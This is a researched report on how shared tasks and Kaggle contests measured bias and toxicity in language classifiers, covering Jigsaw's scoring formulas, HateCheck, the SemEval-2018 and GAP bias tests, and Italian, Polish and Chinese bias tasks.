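BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for the reverse. The subgroup AUC alone would not have revealed the fault in Perspective. An early version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 on template sentences with the word "homosexual", so it could easily tell toxic sentences from harmless ones. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, which means that it ranked a harmless sentence with that word above a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later version, trained with the added Wikipedia passages, reached 0.91. The improvement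 was less clear on real comments. Borkan and colleagues found it mainly in comments under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst.

Kaggle needed one number per team, so the organisers combined the AUCs with a power mean. If *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the values of one measure for *n* groups, then:

M = [(*m*₁⁻⁵ + … + *m*ₙ⁻⁵) / *n*]^(−1/5)

The negative exponent gives low values more weight. If three groups have AUCs of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.80, raising these to the power of −5 gives 1.292, 1.363 and 3.052, which average 1.902. Raising that average to the power of −1/5 gives 0.88, compared with a plain mean of 0.90. At these values, a small improvement for the weakest group increases the result almost three times as much as the same improvement for the strongest.

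The final score was:

0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × (M for subgroup AUC + M for BPSN AUC + M for BNSP AUC)

The formula also appears in *grade.py* in mlebench, an OpenAI benchmark that tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests. That program rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs, which discards most of the ordering that an AUC measures, so its results are not comparable with scores based on unrounded predictions.

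In the 2018 contest, a team had little to gain from correcting false alarms about identity terms. A year later, three-quarters of the score depended on comments that mentioned particular groups. Vasserman reports that more than 3,000 teams took part and that the winners weighted training comments according to the identities mentioned. This is good evidence that participants respond to what the organisers score. However, a model that is better at recognising toxicity overall will also score higher on most of the group AUCs, so a high rank doesn't prove that a team worked on bias.

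### Nine groups out of 24

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 training comments and 24 columns for identities that a comment might mention. Only nine of the identities counted towards the score: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. Transgender, bisexual, Asian, Latino, Hindu and atheist were among the 15 that did not.

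The organisers included only identities with more than 500 examples in the test set, according to *unbiased toxic roberta*, a page by the moderation software company Unitary. A minimum is reasonable because an AUC calculated from a handful of comments is unreliable, but it excludes groups that people rarely mention, even if the comments that do mention them are often abusive. Borkan and colleagues found only 2,499 comments about transgender people in the whole dataset. Of these, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A system could have labelled every harmless comment about transgender people as toxic with hardly any effect on its rank.

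The score also grouped comments by the people they mentioned, not by their authors, so it did not measure the dialect bias that Sap and colleagues described in the same year. A Black user's harmless comment in African American English counted towards the measure for Black people only if it mentioned Black people.

A system could do badly even on a group that did count without losing much of its total score. Suppose a system has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight groups and 0.80 for Muslims. The power mean is still 0.924, and raising the 0.80 to 0.95 would add only 0.0066 to the final score. Borkan and colleagues had warned that single metrics are likely to hide essential information, and they recommended looking at all their measures for every group. They had also proposed two measures that the contest didn't use. These compare the scores of comments that mention a group with the scores of other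 comments, and can detect a shift too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones.

Other researchers adopted the contest's approach. AMI EVALITA 2020 used the three AUCs for a subtask on misogyny but took a plain average over identity terms, so the lowest-scoring term got no extra weight (*Evaluation Metrics*). *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues, lists the power mean of the bias AUCs among the field's metrics.

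### Jigsaw's contests after 2019

Jigsaw dropped the bias measures from its next contest, in 2020, so teams no longer earned separate credit for improving how their systems treated identity terms. The task was to detect toxicity in Wikipedia comments in French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Saifee's *Kaggle 3rd Place Solution* confirms that the official score was ROC AUC. The test set had 63,812 comments, and teams could train on the English data from the earlier contests and 8,000 labelled comments in other languages.

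| Contest | Teams | Official score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Comment, 2018 | 4,551 | Mean ROC AUC over six labels | 0.9886 |
| Unintended Bias, 2019 | More than 3,000 | Overall AUC and power means of group AUCs | 0.9473 |
| Multilingual, 2020 | More than 1,000 | ROC AUC for toxicity | 0.9536 |

The best results come from Unitary's page and are not comparable with one another, because both the data and the formula changed.

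Jigsaw's fourth contest, which opened in 2021, measured how well systems ranked comments by severity. Jigsaw acknowledged that majority votes discard meaningful information and that people have different standards for what is toxic. Expert raters therefore saw two comments at a time and chose the more harmful one. Jigsaw explained that raters agree much more when one comment is obviously worse, but often choose at random when both are harmless. Teams scored about 14,000 comments, and their result was the average agreement between the order of those scores and several hundred thousand of the raters' choices. Where raters disagreed, a perfect result was impossible. If 70% of them considered the first comment in a pair worse, no system could agree with more than 70% of the choices for that pair. The prizes totaled $50,000, according to the San José State University notice *Kaggle Competition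 Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*.

Under this design, differences in severity directly affected the ranking. A system lost points if it scored a mild insult as worse than a threat and the raters did not.

In the 2025 contest, Agile Community Rules Classification, systems received a Reddit comment and a rule and estimated the probability that the comment broke the rule. The contest had no single definition of harm because each Reddit community has its own rules, and the same comment may be acceptable in one and not in another. TheJoAI's *Jigsaw*, a summary of the contest, puts the prizes at $100,000, of which $35,000 went to the winner. At least 2,131 teams took part, judging by a participant's rank on clist.by, a site that tracks programming contests.

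### Large ensembles and small margins

The winners of the first three contests all used ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Different models make partly different mistakes, so combining them cancels some of the mistakes out. One team in the 2018 contest trained about 35 models, trained two more to combine their outputs, and then averaged the predictions of those two.

| System in the 2018 contest | Final score |
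|---|---|
| Simple linear model based on word counts | 0.9821 |
| The team's best single neural network | 0.9857 |
| The team's ensemble of about 35 models | 0.9872 |
| The winning ensemble | 0.9886 |

The team finished in the top 1% but missed a gold medal by 0.0002, which equals two more correctly ordered pairs in 10,000. The participant thought the linear model was arguably the more practical choice because it was much faster to train and easy to deploy. It was also the only one of the team's models that scored higher on the final test data than on the data used for the public ranking during the contest. Still, the differences in the table have some meaning, since the winner put more than a third fewer pairs in the wrong order than the linear model did (1.1% versus 1.8%).

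The winning team had also translated each comment into French, German or Spanish and back to make its training data more varied. Another technique was to predict labels for the test comments and then train on them as if they were correct. Kaggle allowed this, and the team reported that it raised their score from 0.9880 to 0.9885. But a platform would have to keep retraining its system on incoming comments to get the same benefit, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the system would handle future comments.

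Scores on the 2019 leaderboard were similarly close. clist.by's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) shows 0.947 for 4th place, 0.942 for 208th, 0.936 for 628th and 0.930 for 1,770th. The gain of 0.0066 from fixing the low value for Muslims in the example above would have lifted the team in 1,770th place by more than 1,000 places. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* describes a combination of four types of language model that scored 0.94656, enough for the top ten. A single small BERT model scored 0.94295, enough for roughly the top 200.

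By 2025 the models had changed, but ensembles were still common. *Jigsaw Agile Community Rules 15th Solution + α* (hasibirok0, Kinosuke and kfsky, 2025) describes a combination of generative language models, classifiers and a search for similar comments. It lists generative models as the main method among the top teams, including the first- and second-place teams.

Kaggle's test sets were large, but OffensEval's 860 tweets were too few to separate the leading teams reliably. The teams from second to sixth place had macro-F1 scores between 0.815 and 0.806. In the worked example, one tweet changed the score by between 0.0012 and 0.0017, so a net difference of five to seven tweets separated second place from sixth. If two equally good systems disagree on 60 tweets, luck alone will give one of them a lead of at least six tweets about half the time. The order of those five teams is therefore weak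 evidence of which system was better.

Ensembles were less decisive in OffensEval's main subtask. The winning team used a single BERT model with default settings and trained it on the data twice. The organisers' neural baseline scored 0.800, higher than 95 of the 104 teams. For the 2020 edition, Zampieri and colleagues used larger test sets in every subtask, which reduces the influence of luck but does not address errors that rarely appear in the test data.

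### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) looked for such errors with functional testing, a method from software engineering in which each test checks one ability. To decide what to test, they interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research. Several interviewees complained that systems flag people who quote hate speech to condemn it.

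HateCheck has 3,728 sentences in 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.93).

The researchers tested Perspective and two BERT models that they had trained on the 2017 and 2018 Twitter datasets in which Sap and colleagues had found dialect bias. On ordinary test tweets from those datasets, the BERT models had macro-F1 scores of 0.708 and 0.703. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the HateCheck tests.

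| Test | BERT, 2017 data | BERT, 2018 data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 |
| Dehumanising statements | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 |
| Neutral statements with identity terms | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Condemnations that quote hate speech | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |

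Perspective was best at recognising hate but worst on the last three tests, where words typical of hate speech appear in harmless sentences. It did much better on neutral statements with identity terms, where Jigsaw had spent years measuring and correcting errors. This fits the idea that developers improve what they measure, although HateCheck's results can't establish the cause. A fourth system, the commercial SiftNinja, got every neutral statement right, but only because it flagged almost nothing, catching 9% of the hateful sentences.

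The two BERT models would have been practically tied on a leaderboard that showed only macro-F1, but their faults were quite different. The model trained on the 2017 data was right on 35% of sentences about women, compared with about 70% for each of the other six groups. The model trained on the 2018 data was weakest on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. The macro-F1 scores came from different test sets, so this comparison is only illustrative.

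HateCheck's sentences average only nine words and are much simpler than most real posts. Röttger and colleagues say a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and they recommend using HateCheck alongside ordinary test data. They left out anything without a clear right answer, including humour, because interviewees and earlier research disagreed about when a joke is hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides similar tests in ten languages, but without reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalents in most of those languages.

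## How competitions measured gender and racial bias in systems

Organisers use "bias" both for biased text that systems have to find, as in NLPCC's tasks on Chinese dialogue, and for unequal treatment by the systems themselves, as in Jigsaw's 2019 contest. A classifier could find every sexist remark in a test set and still treat people unequally, for example by rating a complaint as angrier when it mentions a woman.

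### Sentence pairs at SemEval-2018

In Task 1 of SemEval-2018, systems estimated how much anger, fear, joy or sadness a tweet expressed, or how positive it was overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) describe a second test set they added to look for unequal treatment. They reasoned that sentences differing only in the gender or race of the person mentioned should get the same score.

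They wrote eleven sentence templates. Seven had a slot for a person and a slot for an emotion word, which gave pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". The other four were neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market". The researchers filled the person slot with 20 expressions like "my mother" and "my father", 20 first names common among African Americans and 20 common among European Americans. With 20 emotion words for each of the seven templates, this produced:

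7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences

The researchers only compared a system's scores with one another, so they did not need annotators to label these sentences or agree on the right answer.

Fifty teams made 219 submissions, each for one emotion or for positivity. The teams were told to run the same system on the tweets and on a second test set "of unknown origin". The organisers explained only after the competition that the second set tested for bias, so no team could tune its system to it. Each team then received its bias results. Only results on the tweets counted towards the ranking, so a team could win with a biased system. In Jigsaw's contest a year later, by contrast, bias measures made up most of the score.

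Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores per submission for gender and 144 for race. Each race pair consisted of the average score for a sentence with African American names and the average for the same sentence with European American names. They counted a difference as consistent only if it passed a strict test of statistical significance.

| Quality predicted | No consistent gender difference | Higher for women | Higher for men | No consistent racial difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
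|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Positivity | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| All submissions | 52 | 98 | 69 | 33 | 103 | 83 |

76% of submissions scored the genders differently, and 85% scored the races differently. Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness for African American names and more joy for European American ones, which matches a common stereotype.

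Among submissions with a consistent gender difference, the average gap was small, at most 0.03, although the scores for one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. The racial gaps were even smaller, partly because averaging over 20 names hides the effect of any single name. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say that the practical effect depends on the application. If a company answered its angriest customers first, a gap of 0.03 would reorder only messages with nearly equal scores.

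### What counted as a biased system

A submission could pass the test and still score sentences about men and women differently. Submissions that passed on anger, meaning they showed no consistent gender difference, had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice as large as those of the submissions that failed. The gaps cancelled out because these submissions scored women higher in some sentences and men higher in others. Most of them also did poorly on the tweets.

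The number of failures also depended on the size of the test. When the researchers used only the neutral sentences, which gave 44 comparisons instead of 1,584, 29 of the 219 submissions had a significant gender difference. The average gaps on these sentences tended to be larger, but having so few comparisons made it harder to rule out chance. The finding that three-quarters of systems were biased is therefore less solid than the findings about the direction and size of the gaps.

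The causes of the bias remained unclear. The organisers' baseline learned only from the task's own tweets, and its racial bias on anger, fear and sadness ran in the opposite direction from that of most submissions. This suggests that the submissions' bias came from other resources the teams used, such as emotion dictionaries and ready-made word representations. But the baseline's bias was tiny, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad left the question to later research.

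Researchers kept using the sentences after the competition. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the collection as one of the earliest made for this purpose and notes that researchers often also apply it to toxicity classifiers.

### The GAP pronoun contest

A 2019 contest on gendered ambiguous pronouns (GAP) required systems to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and measured whether they were as accurate on text about women as on text about men. In "Anna joined Maria's team in Oslo, where she had trained as a child", for example, "she" could refer to either woman.

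Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the GAP*, had built the original dataset at Google from Wikipedia. They were concerned that existing systems learned from text mostly about men. In the test data of OntoNotes, the most widely used dataset for this problem, fewer than a quarter of the gendered pronouns were feminine. Their own search of Wikipedia returned nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so they selected examples to make the numbers equal. They then measured bias as a ratio:

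bias ratio = F1 on feminine pronouns / F1 on masculine pronouns

A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and a lower ratio means the system handles masculine pronouns better. Four existing systems had ratios between 0.82 and 0.92.

The GAP contest ran on Kaggle as part of the first Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing. Google provided $25,000 in prizes and 263 teams took part, according to Webster, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2019), in *Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns (GAP) Shared Task at the Gender Bias in NLP*. Systems received a passage with a pronoun and two names marked, and estimated the probability that the pronoun referred to the first person, the second or neither. The organisers scored 760 new examples on which all three raters had agreed. They hid these among 11,599 unlabelled ones to discourage teams from labelling the test set by hand.

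The bias ratio didn't affect the ranking here either, because the official score was log loss over all the examples. The organisers instead kept the proportion of masculine and feminine pronouns secret. The split was even, so a team that neglected feminine pronouns would have done badly on half the test.

The top three teams had F1 scores of 96.2, 95.7 and 95.4 out of 100, and all three had a ratio of 0.99. Every team that published a paper used BERT, and few did anything specific about gender. The third-placed team gave its system the pronoun's gender as an input and found that this made no difference.

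The organisers wrote that the results tended to support the hypothesis that fair datasets are enough to solve gender bias. The evidence is thin. Testing the hypothesis would have required comparing the same system trained on balanced and on unbalanced examples. BERT had also been trained on Wikipedia as a whole, where fewer than 15% of biographies are about women, so a better model may have narrowed the gap without much help from the balanced data.

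### What a ratio of 0.99 leaves out

When a system makes very few mistakes, its ratio of feminine to masculine F1 has to be close to 1. With an overall F1 of 96.2 and equal numbers of each pronoun, the ratio would be about 0.92 even if every mistake involved a feminine pronoun. The winner's ratio of 0.99 corresponds to an F1 of roughly 96.7 for masculine pronouns and 95.7 for feminine ones. The feminine score fell 4.3 points short of 100, about 30% more than the masculine score's 3.3. However, there were only 380 examples of each gender, so the difference amounts to around four examples and may be due to chance.

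A ratio also conceals how good a system is. One with an F1 of 50 for both genders would have a perfect ratio.

The ratio can't show whether a system would credit a woman's work to a man, because both names in each passage belong to people of the same gender. The test also doesn't focus on stereotypes about jobs. WinoBias and Winogender, two datasets that other researchers published in 2018, test for these stereotypes with sentences about people in various occupations.

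A system that performs equally well across genders on one collection of text may not do so on another. Webster and Recasens's team ran the four existing systems on both GAP and OntoNotes.

| System | Ratio on GAP | Ratio on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 2013 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Neural, 2015 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Neural, 2016 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Neural, 2017 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Which of the four systems looked fairest depended on the dataset. The 2017 system had the best ratio on GAP and the worst on OntoNotes. The rule-based system favoured masculine pronouns on GAP and feminine ones on OntoNotes.

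The contest's organisers did not consider the problem solved. They had tested only one of four possible versions of the task and called for work on other languages and on gender-neutral pronouns such as "they".

### Who is harmed, and how

Neither competition measured how these mistakes affect people. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, found the same omission across the field. They read 146 papers on bias in language systems and compared the harms the researchers cited as motivation with what they measured or tried to reduce.

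Blodgett and colleagues separated two types of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, for example by rejecting qualified women for jobs. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists, as when image results for "nurse" show only women. They also counted worse performance for some groups as representational. They put "questionable correlations" between a system's output and language associated with a group in a separate category. A paper could fall into several categories.

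| Category | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers measuring or reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair distribution of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotypes about groups | 50 | 58 |
| Representational harms other than stereotypes | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| No clear statement | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The largest mismatch is in the first row. Researchers often justified studying stereotypes by mentioning possible effects on hiring, but then didn't measure those effects. Blodgett and colleagues object that this treats stereotyping as harmful only if it keeps someone from getting a job. They argue that stereotyping is harmful in itself, because the way people talk about groups helps maintain social hierarchies.

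Researchers have used "racial bias" to mean different things. In some papers it meant that a system associated African American names with unpleasant words. In others it meant that a toxicity detector gave higher scores to tweets in African American English. The first kind of bias affects people mentioned in a text, while the second affects people who write it.

Blodgett and colleagues cite the SemEval-2018 test as an example of a mismatch between motivation and measurement. Kiritchenko and Mohammad motivated their work with unfair loan decisions, programs that sort job applications, and systems that judge what people of one race or gender say as less positive, but they measured scores for sentences about different groups, not sentences by them. This criticism is fair, although Kiritchenko and Mohammad said they weren't examining accuracy on text by different groups. Blodgett and colleagues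 also give them some credit because the method can test for the well-studied "Angry Black Woman" stereotype, while most papers made little use of research outside the field.

Blodgett and colleagues treated papers by GAP contestants more leniently, leaving them out of their count of papers with vague or missing motives and their counts of techniques. They write that such papers would ideally engage with bias more critically, but that "given the nature of shared tasks it is understandable that they do not". They list ten of these papers, so including them could have raised the first count from 23 to as many as 33.

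The exemption is reasonable for participants, who can't change the task, but it makes the organisers' explanation more important because nobody else has to give one. Blodgett and colleagues did count the organisers' papers. They classified the motives of the original 2018 GAP paper as vague or unstated, and the motive of the 2019 overview as stereotyping, although the bias ratio measures a difference in performance.

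"Language (Technology) is Power" recommends that researchers explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and that they learn from the experiences of the people affected. For GAP, such an explanation might have begun with a particular use, such as a program that compiles facts about people from news articles. Errors with feminine pronouns could leave women's achievements out of the program's database, and the organisers could have measured how many such facts went missing.

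### The case for a narrow test

Kiritchenko and Mohammad argue that researchers should measure biases even when it is unclear how to deal with them, and they present their test sentences as only one of several ways to do so. Because all 219 submissions processed the same sentences, the researchers could compare the results directly. Anyone can also run the sentences through a newer system, so developers can check whether a change made their system worse, which they couldn't learn from a discussion of harm alone.

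Repeatability doesn't make a measure valid, though. Blodgett and colleagues warn that researchers may end up measuring what is convenient instead of what matters most. A more recent study shows how much the choice of test can matter. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (in *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Faleńska, Basta and colleagues, 2025), Aleksandra Sorokovikova and co-authors gave language models personas with different social backgrounds. The persona made almost no difference to scores on a test of general knowledge, but the models' advice on negotiating a salary was clearly biased. Salary advice is much closer to an allocational harm, a type of harm for which competitions are still lacking.

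A narrow test is probably most useful as a warning. A large gap between a system's results for "my son" and "my daughter" sentences is good evidence that something is wrong. If the gap is small, the system may still treat people unequally in ways that the sentences don't cover, so the result is weak evidence of fairness.

### Gender-inclusive Polish

Some recent organisers have set tasks in which systems improve biased language. Task 2 of PolEval 2025, an evaluation campaign for Polish, was about gender-inclusive writing. Polish nouns for people usually have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "nauczyciel" and "nauczycielka" for a teacher. Writers traditionally use the masculine plural for mixed groups, but inclusive writing can use an asterisk to mark forms that cover everyone.

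One subtask was proofreading for inclusive language. *Less is More* (Majczyk, 2025) describes the winning system, a version of the language model Qwen3-8B with additional training. It had an F1 of 0.604, just above the previous best of 0.599, and Majczyk later raised this to 0.628.

In the other subtask, systems translated between Polish and English and had to add or remove the inclusive forms. *Prompt-Based Gender-Inclusive Polish-English Translation* (Wróbel, 2025) describes the winning system, which used a Polish language model and carefully written instructions, without any additional training. The system scored 84.03 out of 100 on chrF, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short sequences of characters.

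The two scores are not comparable, and the higher one doesn't mean translation was closer to being solved. Most characters in a sentence have nothing to do with gender, so a translation can have a high chrF while getting several inclusive forms wrong. The proofreading result suggests that producing these forms is still difficult, at least for a small model. Neither score measures whether readers feel more included, which is the usual reason for using inclusive forms.

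### Stereotypes in Italian texts

GSI:detect, the Italian task on gender stereotypes, tests how well systems find biased text. Its organisers note that developers already try to reduce bias in language models, and ask whether the models can also distinguish stereotyped sentences from others. They suggest such systems could help experts check teaching materials or study journalism. A high score would not show that the system itself treats women and men equally.

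The organisers of GSI:detect collected 1,010 short texts from social media and websites. According to *StereoBusters at GSI:detect* (Greco, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026), four annotators "sensitive to gender-related issues" each decided whether a text contained a stereotype. The official score is the share who answered yes, so it can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. It reflects the opinions of four specialists, not of Italians in general.

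An optional subtask sorted stereotypes into six categories: role, personality, competence, physical, sexual and relational. One text in the personality category claims that a woman is never wrong about her feelings.

Seven teams took part, with 50 entries for the main task and 43 for the subtask, as Comandini, Speranza and colleagues (2026), in *GSI:detect at EVALITA 2026*, report. They ranked the main task by:

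score = 1 / (1 + mean squared error / variance of the official scores)

A perfect system gets 1, and one that answers 0.5 for every text gets about 0.5.

| System | Main task | Categories (micro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 35 examples | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3, no examples | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Organisers' best baseline, GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Answering 0.5 every time | 0.50 | – |

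The winning entry in the main task had a mean squared error of 0.077, according to *GSI:detect at EVALITA 2026*. The square root of that is 0.28, so the entry's typical error was slightly more than one annotator's vote. In *DIAG-Sapienza at GSI:detect*, Sorokoletova, Musumeci and Nardi (2026) report that they produced this entry by giving GPT-5 the organisers' definition of a stereotype and asking for a score, a category and a one-sentence explanation. Their best entry in the subtask came only 14th.

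Greco and colleagues tried to reproduce the disagreement between annotators by choosing four combinations of model and instructions, each imitating one annotator, and averaging their yes-or-no answers. This worked better than a single model on the development texts but worse on the test texts, scoring 0.57 against the single model's 0.63. The 200 development texts were probably too few to learn one person's habits.

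Examples helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most. Without any, its best score on the main task was 0.33, well below the score for answering 0.5 every time, and its best category score was 0.22. With 35 examples, it scored 0.59 on the main task and had the best category score of all. The category results cover only the 568 test texts in which at least one annotator saw a stereotype, so they measure how well a system classifies a stereotype that an annotator has already found.

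## How Chinese-language competitions defined bias and hate speech

Only 4 of SemEval's 96 tasks from 2012 to 2019 covered Chinese. Researchers who wanted to compare systems that detect bias or hate speech in Chinese therefore relied largely on competitions in China. In 2022, NLPCC ran a task on social bias in dialogue. In 2025, it ran one on gender bias, and CCL-Eval ran one on hate speech.

### Who runs the competitions

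A technical committee of the China Computer Federation runs NLPCC. NLPCC's *Call for Shared Task Proposals* for 2025 set deadlines of 13 February for submitting a proposal and 28 February for releasing the data. SemEval's current timetable leaves more than four months between those steps. The two-week gap favours people who already have a labelled dataset, and the organisers of both NLPCC bias tasks had one.

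CCL-Eval began in 2017. According to CCL's *Proceedings of the Evaluation Workshop* (2025), each task has a committee that defines it, supplies the data, scores the entries and recruits reviewers for the participants' papers. Only one of the 12 tasks in 2025 dealt with harmful language, while the others covered subjects such as classical poetry, medical records and handwriting. Hongfei Lin of Dalian University of Technology chaired the workshop with two colleagues and co-organised the hate speech task, which used a dataset from his university.

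### Social bias in replies

The 2022 task used CDial-Bias, a collection of 28,343 questions and replies from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Zhou, Deng and colleagues built it to help developers find bias in chatbots (*Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems*, 2022). They searched for widely discussed keywords on race, gender, region and occupation.

Annotators first decided whether they needed the question to understand the reply. They then marked whether the reply expressed a bias, discussed bias as a subject, or did neither. If it did either, they named the group concerned in their own words and judged the attitude as biased, neutral or anti-bias. One user asks whether the Bai people of Dali are bad-tempered, and the reply is anti-bias because it warns against generalising. A reply claiming that all the researchers at universities are men and all the teaching staff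 are women is biased. Flattering stereotypes also count as biased.

| Topic | Replies | Biased | Anti-bias replies | Groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10,871 | 26% | 155 | 70 |
| Gender | 8,384 | 21% | 78 | 40 |
| Region | 5,031 | 32% | 197 | 41 |
| Occupation | 4,057 | 24% | 24 | 20 |
| All | 28,343 | 26% | 454 | 171 |

At least three people labelled each reply, and one vote, rather than a majority, was enough for the "biased" label because the researchers wanted to avoid missing anything that might offend a group. If 20% of possible annotators object to a remark, three annotators give it the label 49% of the time under this rule (1 − 0.8³), compared with about 10% under a majority vote. The rule also produces more false alarms. If each annotator wrongly objects to 5% of harmless replies, about 14% of harmless replies get the label.

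Under the NLPCC (2022) rules, teams could train on all these labels, but the test data contained only questions and replies. Systems had to label each reply as irrelevant, anti-bias, neutral or biased, and the official score was macro-F1. *Overview of NLPCC 2022 Shared Task 7* (2022) reports 11 teams, 35 submissions and a best score of 0.5903.

The anti-bias class made up 1.6% of the original dataset but counted for a quarter of the competition's score, macro-F1. Zhou and colleagues had compared a simple classifier with one that also learned to predict the extra labels. The second was better at finding biased replies (an F1 of 59.9 against 57.2 out of 100) but worse at finding anti-bias ones (31.9 against 35.3). Both averaged about 55 over the four classes, so the improvement on biased replies would not have raised the competition's score.

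Zhou and colleagues also tested Baidu's commercial filter for toxic text. Its F1 on biased replies was 13.9, below the 27.0 for random guessing, presumably because many of these replies contain no abusive language. A classifier trained on the three topics other than gender recognised gender bias better than one trained on gender alone, but the classifier needed regional examples to recognise regional bias.

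The researchers then used their best classifier to check the answers of four Chinese language models. EVA2.0 gave biased answers most often, but its answers were also the most informative. CDial-GPT gave fewer biased answers, partly because it answered "I don't know" to 13 of 100 sample questions. A low rate of bias in this test could therefore mean a model was fair or that it avoided the subject.

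### CORGI-PM and the gender bias task

The 2025 task covered only gender and used CORGI-PM, a corpus that Zhang, Li and colleagues published in 2023. Their paper, *CORGI-PM*, had already proposed the competition's three steps: detecting biased sentences, classifying the bias and rewriting the sentences without it. The corpus has 32,900 sentences, 5,200 of them biased. The total apparently includes the 5,200 rewritten versions, since there are only 22,500 unbiased sentences.

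To find candidate sentences, the researchers subtracted the numerical representation of "he" from that of "she", which gave a direction from male to female. A word far toward either end of this direction is strongly associated with one gender. "Choreographer" scored as female and "fitness instructor" as male. The researchers took equal numbers of words associated with men and with women, and retrieved sentences containing them from two existing collections of Chinese text. They then scored each whole sentence in the same way and kept those with high scores. This method depends on associations that language models have already learned, so it can miss bias expressed in words that the models don't associate with either gender.

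Six annotators, half of them women, labelled the candidate sentences. In *Overview of the NLPCC 2025 Shared Task*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report agreement of 0.935 on whether a sentence was biased. But they had told annotators to skip sentences they were unsure about, and they excluded sentences on which annotators contradicted each other. This selection may explain much of the agreement, and the corpus has few of the borderline cases that GSI:detect's organisers kept.

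Zhang and colleagues divided biased sentences into three classes, and a sentence could belong to more than one. The classes were stereotyped activities and careers ("Nursing is a job for girls"); stereotyped descriptions and inferences ("She's a woman, so she must be a careful driver"); and attitudes, norms and beliefs ("A husband should earn more than his wife"). They wrote that they had designed their scheme for the Chinese context, but they adapted these classes from an international journal's review of gender stereotypes in early childhood.

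Annotators rewrote each biased sentence while trying to preserve its meaning. They replaced gendered pronouns with neutral ones, or gendered adjectives with neutral descriptions. If neither worked, they added a comment to balance the sentence. The rewritten sentences in the training data averaged 100 characters, compared with 86 for the originals.

### Results in 2025

The corpus had been public for two years, so the organisers supplied new test sentences. They scored detection by F1, classification by macro-F1, and rewriting by the average of three measures of overlap with a human rewrite (BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L). The table combines the organisers' results with those in *From Detection to Mitigation* by Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), who entered as Cloud Lab.

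| Team | Detection | Classification | Rewriting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZZU-NLP | 0.850 | 0.646 | 0.294 | 0.597 |
| YNU-HPCC | 0.714 | 0.509 | 0.293 | 0.505 |
| Prompt | 0.712 | 0.505 | 0.288 | 0.502 |
| Cloud Lab | 0.720 | 0.453 | 0.265 | 0.479 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.653 | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.423 |

Most of the detection scores are less impressive than they look. Wu and colleagues report a test set of 200 sentences, and their precision and recall figures fit an even split between biased and unbiased ones. On that set, a system that called every sentence biased would score 0.667, which is above the baseline. The Prompt team found all 100 biased sentences but also flagged 81 of the 100 unbiased ones. Cloud Lab wrongly flagged 76. Only the winner was clearly good at telling the two apart, wrongly flagging 23 unbiased sentences and missing 9 biased ones.

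The winner's classification F1 of 0.646 is doubtful. Wu and colleagues list its precision as 0.543 and its recall as 0.576, which would give an F1 of about 0.56, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The team would have won the subtask and the competition either way.

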